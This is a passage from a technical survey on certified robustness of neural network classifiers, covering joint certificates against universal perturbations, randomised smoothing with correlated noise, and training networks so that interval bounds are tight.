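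For 100 images and ten classes, the program has 1,000 integer variables however large the network is. An exact description of the network would need one for every unstable neuron and every image, or 300,000 if each image had 3,000 unstable neurons. The program needs fewer variables because it relies on the linear bounds, but these can be too loose to certify an image. If bᵢₖ is negative, the bound fails even with no perturbation (d = 0), so requiring all the images to share one perturbation cannot help certify that image.

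Zeng and colleagues compared the method with certifying each input separately, using auto_LiRPA as the verifier for both. The table shows certified accuracy on 100 random images, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Training | ε | Separate | Shared pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | Ordinary | 4/255 | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Ordinary | 8/255 | 52.3% | 63.3% |
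| MNIST, four-layer convolutional | Adversarial | 32/255 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | Ordinary | 8/255 | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-2B | Adversarial | 3/255 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B | Adversarial | 3/255 | 0% | 0% |

The largest gain in any of their tests was 12.7 percentage points. Sharing helps most when separate certification succeeds for about half the images. At 94%, few images remain to be certified, and at 0%, the linear bounds are probably too loose, for the reason just given.

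Zeng and colleagues also used the method to compare defences at ε = 16/255. Certified accuracy was 29.0% after training against universal perturbations, 30.7% after ordinary adversarial training and 95.7% after training with IBP. They were surprised that ordinary adversarial training did better than training against universal perturbations, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. They add that training against universal perturbations can do better at a larger radius, but their table for 80/255 shows 0% for both. All these results are labelled as coming from ResNet-4B on CIFAR-10, a combination for which they certified nothing at 3/255 after adversarial training. They also report accuracies close to 99% without perturbation for the same networks, which is more typical of MNIST, so the label may be wrong.

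For backdoors, the certificate is informative only if the trigger is faint. When a trigger changed pixels by at most 5/255, the certified accuracy of the affected network dropped sharply before ε reached that size. A trigger that turns black pixels white needs ε = 255/255, which allows the attacker to replace the whole image, so nothing can be certified for any useful network. To find the class that such a trigger targets, Zeng and colleagues trained ten networks adversarially on the suspect data and gave them random noise as input. Only the target class had a high certified rate, and the rate rose with the share of poisoned training images. This test provides a useful warning sign but doesn't prove that a data set is clean.

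### From a sample to the population

A certificate for 100 images does not directly cover the images that the network will meet later. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract an allowance t from the certified accuracy on a random sample of n images. With a confidence of 1 − ξ, the remainder is a lower bound on the worst-case accuracy in the whole population. The allowance solves

(1 + 4t) ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) ln(1/ξ).

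For n = 100 and 90% confidence, ξ is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.092 and t is about 0.115. If the program certifies 67% of the sample, the network classifies at least 55.5% of the population correctly under any single perturbation within the limit. For n = 1,000, t falls to 0.035. In the paper's example with 1,000 MNIST images and ε = 6/255, the final bound is 84.7%, which corresponds to certifying about 88.2% of the sample.

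The allowance t doesn't need to be larger to account for the program's search through infinitely many patterns on the same sample. Let d* be the pattern that does the most damage in the population. Because d* doesn't depend on the sample, the certified share at d* in the sample exceeds the corresponding share in the population by more than t with probability at most ξ. The program's minimum over all patterns can't be higher than the sample's share at d*, so the search can only make the estimate more cautious. Subtracting t from that minimum therefore gives a number that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, is no higher than the network's accuracy at d*.

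The allowance could be slightly smaller. Zeng and colleagues use Bennett's inequality and insert the largest variance that a yes-or-no outcome can have. Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler, gives

t = √(ln(1/ξ) / (2n)),

or 0.107 for the same 100 images. Both versions assume that the sample and the later images come independently from the same distribution. A guarantee based on photographs taken by day says nothing about photographs taken at night.

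### Optimising the bounds together

This method considers the images together only in the final program, after the verifier has chosen the slope of every ReLU's lower line separately for each image. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* presents RACoon, a verifier that chooses these slopes for several images together.

Suppose for simplicity that there is one rival class, so each image has a single bound aᵢ·d + bᵢ. To test whether one pattern can defeat a whole group of images, RACoon starts from a linear program: minimise v subject to

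aᵢ·d + bᵢ ≤ v for every image i in the group.

The solution is the lowest value that the largest bound can take. If it is at least zero, every pattern leaves at least one margin non-negative. For images A and B, the larger of 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d is lowest at d = 0, where both are 0.5, so no pattern makes both margins negative.

This program needs fixed values for aᵢ and bᵢ, but these change with the slopes. RACoon therefore uses the dual problem, which gives each image a weight λᵢ ≥ 0, with weights that add up to 1. A weighted average of the bounds never exceeds the largest of them, so the minimum of the average is a lower bound on v. Since d ranges over a box, we can write that minimum down directly:

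G = Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ − ε Σⱼ |Σᵢ λᵢaᵢⱼ|,

where j runs over the pixels. Coefficients from different images are added before the absolute value is taken, so they can cancel. For A and B, with weight λ on A, this gives G = 0.5 − |2λ − 1|. Putting all the weight on one image gives −0.5, the value from separate certification, while equal weights give 0.5. If the pattern has a limited Euclidean length instead, the Euclidean length of the weighted sum replaces the sum of absolute values.

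The formula also indicates how much a shared pattern limits an attacker. Suppose the coefficients of n images are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance, and that the constants bᵢ are equal. Averaging the coefficients shrinks their typical size by a factor of √n, so making all n bounds fail at once requires an ε about √n times as large as for a single image, or 41% larger for two images. The increase is presumably smaller for real networks, since universal attacks succeed when the coefficients of many images point in similar directions.

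RACoon improves G by gradient steps, changing the weights and the ReLU slopes together. As with α-CROWN, it can stop at any time and still have a sound bound. Joint optimisation can find slopes that would look bad for one image alone. Let image A have the margin ReLU(d) − 0.2 and image B the margin 0.3 − d, again with d between −1 and 1. A fails for d ≤ 0.2 and B for d ≥ 0.3, so no pattern defeats both. The lower line for A is αd − 0.2, whose minimum is −α − 0.2. An optimiser that considers only A therefore picks α = 0. The bound is then −0.2 everywhere, and d = 1 appears to defeat both images. With α = 1, the worst value for A drops to −1.2, but the average of the two bounds is

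½(d − 0.2) + ½(0.3 − d) = 0.05,

which proves that they cannot fail together.

RACoon cannot optimise every group of images, since 20 images form more than a million groups. It first sets aside the images that it can certify separately, which loses no precision. From the rest, it takes the six that came closest to being certified and optimises every group of up to four, 56 groups in all. With ten classes, each image has nine incorrect classes, and the number of combinations of these grows exponentially with group size. RACoon therefore optimises only for the incorrect class with the lowest bound on each image and uses the resulting slopes for the others. It then passes all the bounds to an integer program like the one Zeng and colleagues use.

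### How much the joint bounds gain

Each network was tested 10 times, with 20 random images per test for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10. The table gives average certified accuracies for five of the 14 networks. COLT and DiffAI are methods for training networks that are easier to certify. The column "slopes per image" refers to bounds that the verifier optimised for each image alone before running the integer program.

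| Network | ε | Separate | Zeng and colleagues | Slopes per image | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, ordinary training | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 50.5% | 54.0% |
| MNIST, small, COLT | 0.15 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small, IBP | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, medium, IBP | 3/255 | 46.0% | 50.0% | 63.0% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, large, DiffAI | 3/255 | 17.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

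The headline gains over the method of Zeng and colleagues are 16.5 percentage points for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-10, but only part of them comes from linking the images. For the small CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP, optimising the slopes for each image separately adds 12 of the 22 points, and joint optimisation adds the other 10. For the COLT network, the corresponding gains are 3.5 and 13 points. Joint optimisation adds nothing on the large CIFAR-10 network.

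RACoon took at most 8 seconds per test for MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10, while the older method took at most about 3.5. Most of the benefit comes from considering images in pairs. In tests on four MNIST networks, adding groups of three and four raised certified accuracy by at most one percentage point. This makes sense because if the same perturbation can't make any two images in a set of six fail, at least five are always classified correctly.

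The same calculation bounds the errors in a string of digits. If one perturbation is applied to 20 images of binary digits, the largest possible number of misread digits is 20 minus the smallest possible number read correctly. For one network trained with IBP, the proven limit was 11 misread digits with the method of Zeng and colleagues and three with RACoon.

With so few images, these results imply much less about the population. The allowance for 20 images at 90% confidence is 0.276, which reduces the ordinarily trained MNIST network's 54% to about 26.5%. Using more images reduces the allowance, but six images are then a smaller share of the sample, so optimising only their bounds can raise the certified accuracy by less. For this network, the advantage over the older method shrank from six points with 20 images to one point with 50. The COLT network, however, still gained 15.8 points with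 50 images. Six images out of 50 could account for only 12 points, so that test probably used other settings or a less complete search for the older method.

### Splitting and differences between runs

RACoon is incomplete, and *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* leaves combining it with branch and bound to future work. RABBit, a later verifier, combines the two by splitting on ReLUs in several runs of the network and bounding the runs jointly in each case. In the example with the margins ReLU(d) − 0.2 and 0.3 − d, such a split makes a good slope unnecessary. For d ≤ 0, the margin of B is at least 0.3. For d ≥ 0, the ReLU is linear, and the average of the margins is again 0.05.

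Another approach, used by the verifier RaVeN, bounds the difference between two runs at each layer. If two images receive the same pattern, their values at a neuron in the first hidden layer differ by a constant, because the pattern's contribution cancels. Suppose the values are z and z + 0.1, with z between −1 and 1. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the outputs differ by at most 0.1. A verifier that relaxes the ReLU separately for each run allows a difference of up to 0.55.

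Athavale and colleagues track differences for a related problem, global robustness. Their inputs x and y can be any two points in a large box, as long as no coordinate differs by more than ε, so they are not two known images with a common perturbation. Any classifier that uses more than one class has points arbitrarily close together on either side of a decision boundary, so one cannot require x and y always to have the same class. They therefore require agreement only when the network is confident, meaning that it assigns its chosen class a probability above a threshold τ. The asymmetric version requires agreement whenever the network is confident about x, while the symmetric version, which is easier to satisfy, requires it only when the network is confident about both inputs.

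Their encoding gives the two inputs one common noise symbol per coordinate and a small private one each. For a coordinate between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1,

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₀ + 0.05e₁ and y = 0.5 + 0.45e₀ + 0.05e₂.

The difference between x and y is 0.05e₁ − 0.05e₂, which never exceeds 0.1 in absolute value, and the two forms together describe exactly the permitted pairs. If x and y had only private symbols, their difference could reach 1. If they shared all their symbols, the difference would always be 0, and the verifier would miss real failures.

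Sharing symbols at the input isn't enough, because each run adds its own error symbol at an unstable ReLU. If both runs have the same input e₁ to such a neuron, subtracting their DeepZ outputs leaves 0.25e₂ − 0.25e₃, although the true outputs are always equal. A differential zonotope avoids this by carrying a separate affine form for the difference, which here is 0 both before and after the ReLU.

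If the probability of a class exceeds τ, its score must exceed every other score by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is 2.2 for τ = 0.9. For each pair of different classes, a linear program at the output checks whether one output can meet this condition for the first class while the other meets it for the second. If this is impossible for every pair of classes, the property holds. Otherwise, the verifier splits the range of a noise symbol and tries again. Splitting the input box and checking each half separately would be unsound, because it would miss pairs with x in one half and y in the other.

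In tests, this method handled networks with up to 500 ReLUs, compared with about 15 for the previous verifier of the same property. For a network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor values, it proved the asymmetric property for ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.99 in 2.5 seconds. At τ = 0.9 it could prove only the symmetric version, and at τ = 0.6 it found a counterexample to that version. Training had penalised large weights in this network, which may have made it easier to verify. Verifying an aircraft collision network with 300 ReLUs took almost two hours at ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.7, and the proof covers only part of the input space. A high threshold τ weakens the guarantee because the property does not restrict pairs of inputs about which the network is less confident.

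### Many predictions from one input

A related problem arises when a network makes many predictions from a single input. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel of a photograph, and a graph neural network may classify every node of a graph, such as every paper in a citation network. An attacker can submit only one altered photograph or graph, so the same change affects all the predictions. Certifying each prediction separately ignores this constraint and allows a different altered input for each one. Schuchardt and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with collective certificates, which bound how many predictions a single altered input can change.

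One certification method for graphs uses the fact that a node's prediction usually depends only on nearby nodes, so an attacker has to divide a limited number of changes among different parts of the graph. Suppose ten predictions depend on ten separate neighbourhoods, each prediction withstands any two changes in its own neighbourhood, and the attacker can make six changes in total. Certifying each prediction separately guarantees none of them, because the attacker could make all six changes in any one neighbourhood, which could be enough to overturn its prediction. But overturning a prediction takes at least three changes in its neighbourhood, so the attacker can overturn at most two, and at least eight of the ten remain stable.

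If neighbourhoods overlap, one change can count against several predictions. Let yₘ be 1 if the attacker overturns prediction m and 0 otherwise, let rₘ be the number of changes it provably withstands, and let cᵥ be the number of changes at node v. The attacker's best result is at most the maximum of Σyₘ subject to

Σᵥ cᵥ ≤ R and (rₘ + 1)yₘ ≤ Σ cᵥ over the nodes v that influence prediction m,

where R is the total number of changes allowed. This is again an integer program whose size doesn't depend on the number of neurons. Allowing yₘ and cᵥ to be fractions turns it into a linear program, which is easier to solve and still gives a sound upper bound on the number of overturned predictions.

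If all ten predictions depended on the same nodes, the program would treat three changes there as enough to overturn all ten, and it would prove nothing. It records only where the attacker makes changes and how many, so it cannot account for one prediction being overturned only by raising a value and another only by lowering it. The linear bounds used for universal perturbations include the direction of change, so they could still rule out a joint failure when the predictions depend on exactly the same inputs, as they did for images A and B.

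## Randomised smoothing with correlated noise

The verifiers described so far bound a network layer by layer, which becomes slow and loose on large networks. Randomised smoothing needs no access to the layers. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and returns the class with the most votes. The share of votes determines the radius within which an attacker can move the input without changing the returned class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact radius for Gaussian noise and applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, where no other kind of certified defence had been feasible.

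### The radius for independent noise

Let f be the original network, and let the noise in each input value be normal with standard deviation σ, independently of the others. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give for the noisy input. If this class has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, then g returns the same class at x + d for every perturbation d with

‖d‖₂ < R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

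where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With two classes, this simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the radius is 0.64. For a CIFAR-10 image, the ball of this radius contains a box in which every value can change by almost 3/255. The noise has a typical length of about 28, which is much larger than the perturbations it protects against.

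The proof looks for the network that would do worst. Moving the input by d also moves the centre of the noise. Among all networks that vote for class A with probability p_A around x, the one that loses the most votes is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to d. Around x + d, it votes for A with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖d‖₂/σ),

which in the two-class case drops to one half exactly at ‖d‖₂ = R. Any other network with the same p_A keeps at least as many votes. Since this worst case is a possible network, no larger radius can follow from the vote shares alone.

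### What the guarantee covers

The certificate applies to g, not to a single run of f, so anyone who wants the protection has to deploy the vote. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They first run f on 100 noisy copies to guess the winner, then on 100,000 fresh ones to get a lower bound on p_A. They use one minus this bound for p_B, and abstain if the bound on p_A is at most one half. For each image, the chance of returning a false certificate is at most 0.1%. In the example, 90,000 votes out of 100,000 give a lower bound of about 0.897, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.63.

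Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies vote for the same class, the lower bound on that class's probability is 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed 3.8σ. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still gives tens or hundreds of thousands of samples as typical.

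A prediction without a radius needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of the ImageNet test images because the vote was too close, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. An attacker can exploit this by moving the input towards the edge of the certified ball, where the winner's probability may be barely above one half. Within the ball, the attacker can't change the decision of g but may often force the program to abstain.

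### From a ball to an ellipsoid

Now let the noise have a covariance matrix S, which must be invertible. We can write it as S^(1/2)v, where the entries of v are independent with standard deviation 1. In the coordinates u = S^(−1/2)x, the noise is simply v, and a perturbation d becomes S^(−1/2)d. The theorem for independent noise assumes nothing about the network, so it also holds in these coordinates. The decision of g is therefore constant for

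‖S^(−1/2)d‖₂ = √(dᵀS⁻¹d) < r = ½ [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

This set is an ellipsoid that extends furthest in the directions in which the noise varies most. Here we obtain the ellipsoid as a result, whereas in the section on linear bounds we chose one as the input set. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) prove the same result in *ANCER* by bounding how quickly Φ⁻¹ of a vote share can change as the input moves.

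Suppose the noise on two pixels has standard deviation 0.5 and correlation 0.9, and the vote shares are again 0.9 and 0.1. The certified ellipse extends 0.88 in the direction where both pixels brighten equally and 0.20 in the perpendicular direction, while independent noise gives 0.64 in every direction. Correlation therefore raises the certified limit on each pixel's change from 0.45 to 0.62 when both brighten equally, but lowers it from 0.45 to 0.14 when one brightens and the other darkens by the same amount.

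But p_A also depends on the noise. To see the combined effect, take a two-class linear classifier whose margin is m at x and m + w·d at x + d. Its vote share is Φ(m/√(wᵀSw)), so the certificate covers all d with

√(dᵀS⁻¹d) < m/√(wᵀSw).

Suppose the classifier compares the two pixels, with w = (1, −1), and a change in brightness adds s to both. No such change affects the decision. If the noise has correlation ρ, the certified limit on s is

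(m/2) √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)),

which is 0.5m for independent noise and 2.2m for ρ = 0.9. If the classifier adds the pixels instead, with w = (1, 1), the limit on s is m/2 for every ρ. That is already the true limit, so correlation can't improve it. Correlation only makes the certificate worse for opposite changes in the two pixels, where the limit falls from 0.5m to 0.11m even though such changes never affect this classifier. Correlated noise is therefore most useful when the perturbation moves the pixels together and the network responds to their differences.

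### Is a larger volume better?

If the noise in every pair of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values has correlation 0.9, the largest certified brightness shift is 53 times as large as with independent noise, given the same vote shares and the same noise level per value. In every direction perpendicular to a brightness shift, the certified limit falls to 32% of its value with independent noise. These directions span 3,071 dimensions, so the volume of the certified region shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵³⁴.

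Eiras and colleagues compare certificates by volume, using a "proxy radius" proportional to the nth root of the volume in n dimensions. By this measure, the correlated noise scores about a third as high as independent noise. The comparison is reasonable if the direction of the perturbation is unknown. If the perturbation is a change in brightness, however, only one direction matters, and nearly all the volume of the ball covers images that will never occur. Eiras and colleagues also propose a stricter test, in which one certificate is superior only if its region contains the other's, but here neither region contains the other.

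Their method, ANCER, searches for the noise that gives the largest volume for each image, while trying to keep the best ball inside the ellipsoid. On CIFAR-10, with a network trained as in the 2019 paper, the average proxy radius was 0.72 with a fixed σ, 1.12 with the best σ for each image and 1.77 with ANCER. The theorem allows any invertible covariance, but for efficiency these experiments used only diagonal matrices, which give each pixel its own noise level without correlating the noise between pixels. A full covariance matrix for a CIFAR-10 image would have about 4.7 million distinct entries to choose.

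Non-Gaussian noise produces regions of other shapes. *UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022) approximates the radius numerically for any continuous noise distribution by searching for the shortest perturbation on the region's boundary. Its results closely match the known formulas, but if the search misses the shortest perturbation, the reported radius is too large, so the result is weaker than a proof.

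### Discarding impossible copies

Another way to make noise respect a constraint is to draw independent noise and discard the noisy copies of the input that violate the constraint. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can invalidate the certified radius. The usual formula uses the share of all copies that the network assigns to a class, but this method computes the share from only the copies it keeps, and the fraction it keeps changes as the input moves.

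In their example, the input is a single number with σ = 1. The program keeps a copy only if it is below −1, where the network votes for class 0, or above 1, where it votes for class 1. At the input −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. This is too large, because the decision changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Counting the discarded copies in the total gives vote shares of 18.4% and 13.6%, and the formula then gives the correct radius of 0.1.

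Khilji and colleagues also prove that the usual formula remains valid if the set of permitted copies is convex. One may therefore discard copies that have pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1 or break any other linear constraints. The images that rotation produces lie on a curve, so they are not a convex set.

### Choosing the noise for each input

Choosing a different covariance for each image creates another problem, because the certificate at x covers only votes that use the noise chosen for x, and the program might choose different noise at x + d. Eiras and colleagues deal with this by storing the regions they have certified and, in their reported results, abstaining whenever two regions intersect. The answers can then depend on the order of the inputs, and each one takes longer to compute as more regions are stored.

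Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) show in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that certification needs no memory if the noise level is constant near the input. If the noise level is constant within a distance R_σ of the input, and the vote at that level has a certified radius R_c, then the decision is constant within the smaller of the two distances. This holds because the program uses the same noise throughout that region and so acts there as an ordinary smoothed classifier. Their theorem is for a scalar σ, but the same reasoning applies to a covariance matrix. The certificate then covers the part of the ellipsoid in which the matrix is constant.

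A second smoothed network picks σ from a short list, so that σ can be certified as constant. If the two certificates fail with probabilities of at most α and β, the combined certificate fails with probability at most α + β, even if the failures are correlated.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet for Euclidean balls:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019), best σ for each radius | 49% | 37% | 19% |
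| Eiras and colleagues (2021), diagonal covariance for each image, with memory | 70% | 62% | 42% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5, as tested by Sun and colleagues (2025) | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0, as tested by Sun and colleagues (2025) | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Sun and colleagues (2025), σ chosen for each image | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

At each of these radii, one of the fixed noise levels does better than the adaptive method, but adapting lets a single classifier work at both small and large radii. With σ = 0.5, the 10,000 copies used in these tests can't certify a radius above 1.6, which explains the 0%. ANCER's figures are the highest, but they come from a system that must store earlier inputs, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

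### Noise in the parameters of a transformation

As the correlation between all pixels approaches 1, the noise becomes a random change in brightness. In the limit, the covariance matrix is no longer invertible, but one can smooth over the brightness shift itself. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) generalises this to other transformations by applying them with random parameters and taking a vote. If the brightness shift is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.3 and p_A is 0.9, the decision is constant for shifts of up to 0.3 × 1.28 = 0.38. The noise preserves the contrast between pixels, so the network should recognise more of the noisy copies than it would with independent noise of the same size.

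This works because two brightness shifts in a row equal a single shift by their sum (as long as no pixel reaches black or white), so an attacker's shift only moves the centre of the noise. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always gives the same image as applying it once with some other parameter. Gaussian blur is resolvable because two blurs in a row equal a single blur with the sum of their variances.

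Blur can only increase, so they use noise that is never negative, and they find that an exponential distribution works better here than a Gaussian. A bound is easy to derive. Let the random blur variance be exponential with mean μ, and let the attacker add a blur of variance a. The density of any total variance is then at most e^(a/μ) times what it was without the attack, so the share of wrong votes grows by at most that factor. The correct class keeps its majority if

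a < μ ln[1/(2(1 − p_A))],

which is 1.6μ for p_A = 0.9.

Rotation isn't resolvable, because each rotation interpolates between pixels and interpolating twice blurs the image. A shift along a single row has the same problem. Moving the row 0, 1, 0 by half a pixel gives two pixels of 0.5, and another half-pixel move gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, whereas moving the original row by one whole pixel keeps it sharp. An attacker's rotation followed by a random one is therefore not the same as a single random rotation, and the simple argument fails.

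For such transformations, TSS samples many angles and adds noise to the pixels of each rotated image. The smoothed classifier must return the correct class at each sampled angle, with a certified ball large enough to contain the images at the angles in between. TSS checks the ball's size by bounding how quickly the image changes with the angle, as the deterministic certificates for rotation do. Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of ImageNet images for rotations of up to 30° in either direction, which they believed to be the first substantial result of this kind on such large images.

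More recent work has extended smoothing to transformations with no simple formula. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) takes the vote over synthesised views of a radar image and reports much better accuracy under attack than ordinary smoothing with the same number of classifier runs. These results are for particular attacks, so they aren't comparable with the certified 30.4%.

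### When the perturbation itself is random

In smoothing, the defender adds the noise and the attacker chooses the worst perturbation. If the perturbation is itself random, as with sensor noise, one can instead bound the probability that the original network fails. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) does this with the linear bounds from back-substitution. If the margin is at least a·x + c, it is positive whenever a·x + c is, and the distribution of a linear function is much easier to work out than that of a network's output.

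For Gaussian noise with covariance S around x₀, the linear bound is itself normal with mean μ = a·x₀ + c and variance aᵀSa. It is therefore positive with probability

Φ(μ/√(aᵀSa)).

A Gaussian draw can fall outside the set on which the linear bound holds, so one must subtract the probability of such a draw. With several rival classes, the total failure probability is at most the sum of the failure probabilities for each class.

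In the earlier two-pixel example, the noise in each pixel has standard deviation 0.1 and the correlation is 0.9, so the difference between the two noise values has standard deviation 0.045. If the bound depends on this difference and μ is 0.1, the bound is positive in 98.7% of draws. If the bound also holds on a set that contains 99.9% of draws, the margin is positive with probability at least 98.6%. With independent noise, the bound would be positive in only 76% of draws. Minimising the same bound over the 95% ellipsoid from the section on linear bounds would not prove that the margin is positive, because the difference can fall by 0.11 there, which is more than μ.

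For independent noise that is symmetric and stays within ε of each pixel's value, Weng and colleagues bound the failure probability by

exp(−μ²/(2ε²‖a‖₂²)).

To guarantee a failure probability below 0.01%, μ must be at least 4.3ε‖a‖₂, whereas a worst-case certificate requires μ to exceed ε‖a‖₁. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image had equal weight, ‖a‖₁ would be 28 times ‖a‖₂, and the permitted ε would be about 6.5 times as large. In the experiments, the permitted ε at this failure probability was about 1.8 times as large as with CROWN and 3.5 times as large as with CNN-Cert, a related method for convolutional networks. These gains are probably smaller partly because the linear bounds loosen as ε grows.

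Independence matters because the gain comes from random changes in different pixels cancelling out. If all the pixels move together and their coefficients have the same sign, nothing cancels and the advantage over the worst case mostly disappears.

The percentages in the two methods also mean different things. The 99.9% in smoothing is the confidence in the sampling procedure, and a correct certificate covers every perturbation in the ball or ellipsoid. PROVEN's 99.99% is the share of random perturbations that the network withstands, so an attacker who can choose the perturbation could pick one from the remaining 0.01%.

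## Training networks so that their certificates are tight

The verifiers in the earlier sections compute tighter bounds on a network that is already trained. One can also train the network so that fast, loose bounds become tight. IBP training does this, and the best methods for certifying boxes still build on it. It reduces accuracy, though, because the network has to satisfy the bounds as well as fit the data.

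### The interval loss

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does. For an image whose margins over the rival classes are m₁, m₂, …, the usual loss is

ln(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …),

which is close to zero when every margin is large and positive. IBP training replaces each margin by its IBP lower bound over the box. A lower margin always means a higher loss, so the result is at least as high as the loss of any image in the box, and reducing it lowers a proven limit on the worst case.

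Starting training at the full ε can produce a network that ignores its input. In an untrained network the intervals widen from layer to layer, and the lower bounds on the margins can be far below zero. With ten classes there are nine bounds, and if each is −10, the loss is about 12.2. A network whose weights are all zero gives every class the same score for any image, and its loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. Training can therefore lower the loss by shrinking the weights toward zero.

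Gowal and colleagues therefore raised ε gradually from zero, where the interval loss equals the ordinary loss. They also minimised a mixture,

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (interval loss).

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the first schedule, which lowered κ from 1 to 0 while raising ε, took hundreds of passes through the training data. Shi and colleagues shortened it by scaling the initial weights so that the intervals don't widen from layer to layer, and by adding a penalty that keeps the bounds under control early in training.

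### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Any sound bound on the margins can replace IBP in this loss. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that tighter bounds gave worse networks, contrary to what one would expect. They trained the same networks with five kinds of bounds and certified each network with the bounds used to train it. They scored the tightness of each kind of bound by the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε for an ordinarily trained MNIST network. The last two columns give certified accuracy after training, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

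| Bounds | Tightness score | Loss can jump | Highly sensitive | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | no | no | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | yes | no | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN, hidden ranges from IBP | 2.15 | yes | yes | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | no | yes | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | yes | yes | 70.2% | out of memory |

hBox keeps exact formulas wherever it can and falls back on an interval at each unstable ReLU. It is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network, so the best network for hBox must have a certified accuracy at least as high as the best network for IBP. Training with hBox evidently didn't find such a network. The problem must therefore lie in the search for good weights.

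Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss, the first of which is discontinuity. Suppose a score is ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x ranges over [−1, 1] and w is a weight between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 1 for every such w, and IBP finds it. CROWN, like DeepPoly, chooses between two lower lines for the ReLU. For w ≤ 0 it uses slope 0, which gives the correct bound of 1. For w > 0 it uses slope 1, and the bound becomes the minimum of x + w + 1, which is w. As w rises past zero, the bound drops from 1 to 0. Training follows the gradient, the local slope of the loss, which carries no information about the other side of a jump.

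The second property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound can become as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights are shifted along a line, every IBP bound is piecewise linear in the size of the shift. DeepZ multiplies each unstable neuron by u/(u − l), where both u and l depend on the weights, so later layers multiply and add fractions of fractions. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the upper limit on the degree of the resulting polynomials is 60,000. Functions of this kind can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

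Jovanović and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an experiment with artificially loosened intervals. A network trained with every interval widened by 1 on each side before each ReLU still reached a certified accuracy of 80.0% on MNIST. They then let the extra width jump between 0 and 1 as the bounds moved, so the intervals were never wider than under constant widening. Certified accuracy fell to 57.0% with jumps 0.001 apart, but was 81.8% with jumps 1 apart, slightly better than with constant widening. Tighter bounds can therefore train worse networks when they make the loss harder to optimize. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the jumps, because spacing them closely also makes the slopes between them about 1,000 times steeper.

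The paradox has exceptions. On one Fashion-MNIST network, CROWN with hidden ranges from IBP reached 41.1%, compared with 40.4% for IBP alone. The CROWN-IBP training method, which starts with those bounds and gradually shifts to pure IBP, often beats IBP alone. But when Jovanović and colleagues modified the tighter bounds to remove the jumps or reduce the sensitivity, they usually made something else worse, and no modification beat IBP.

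### Propagation tightness and what it costs

Mao and colleagues use propagation tightness τ to explain why IBP's very loose bounds end up certifying anything, because a smooth loss doesn't account for this. The section on IBP defined τ as the radius of the smallest box around the true outputs divided by the radius of the IBP box. τ is 1 when IBP is exact and 5/11, or 0.45, in the steering example. For two layers without ReLUs, with random normal weights and n neurons between them, τ is about √(π/(2n)), or 0.056 for n = 500.

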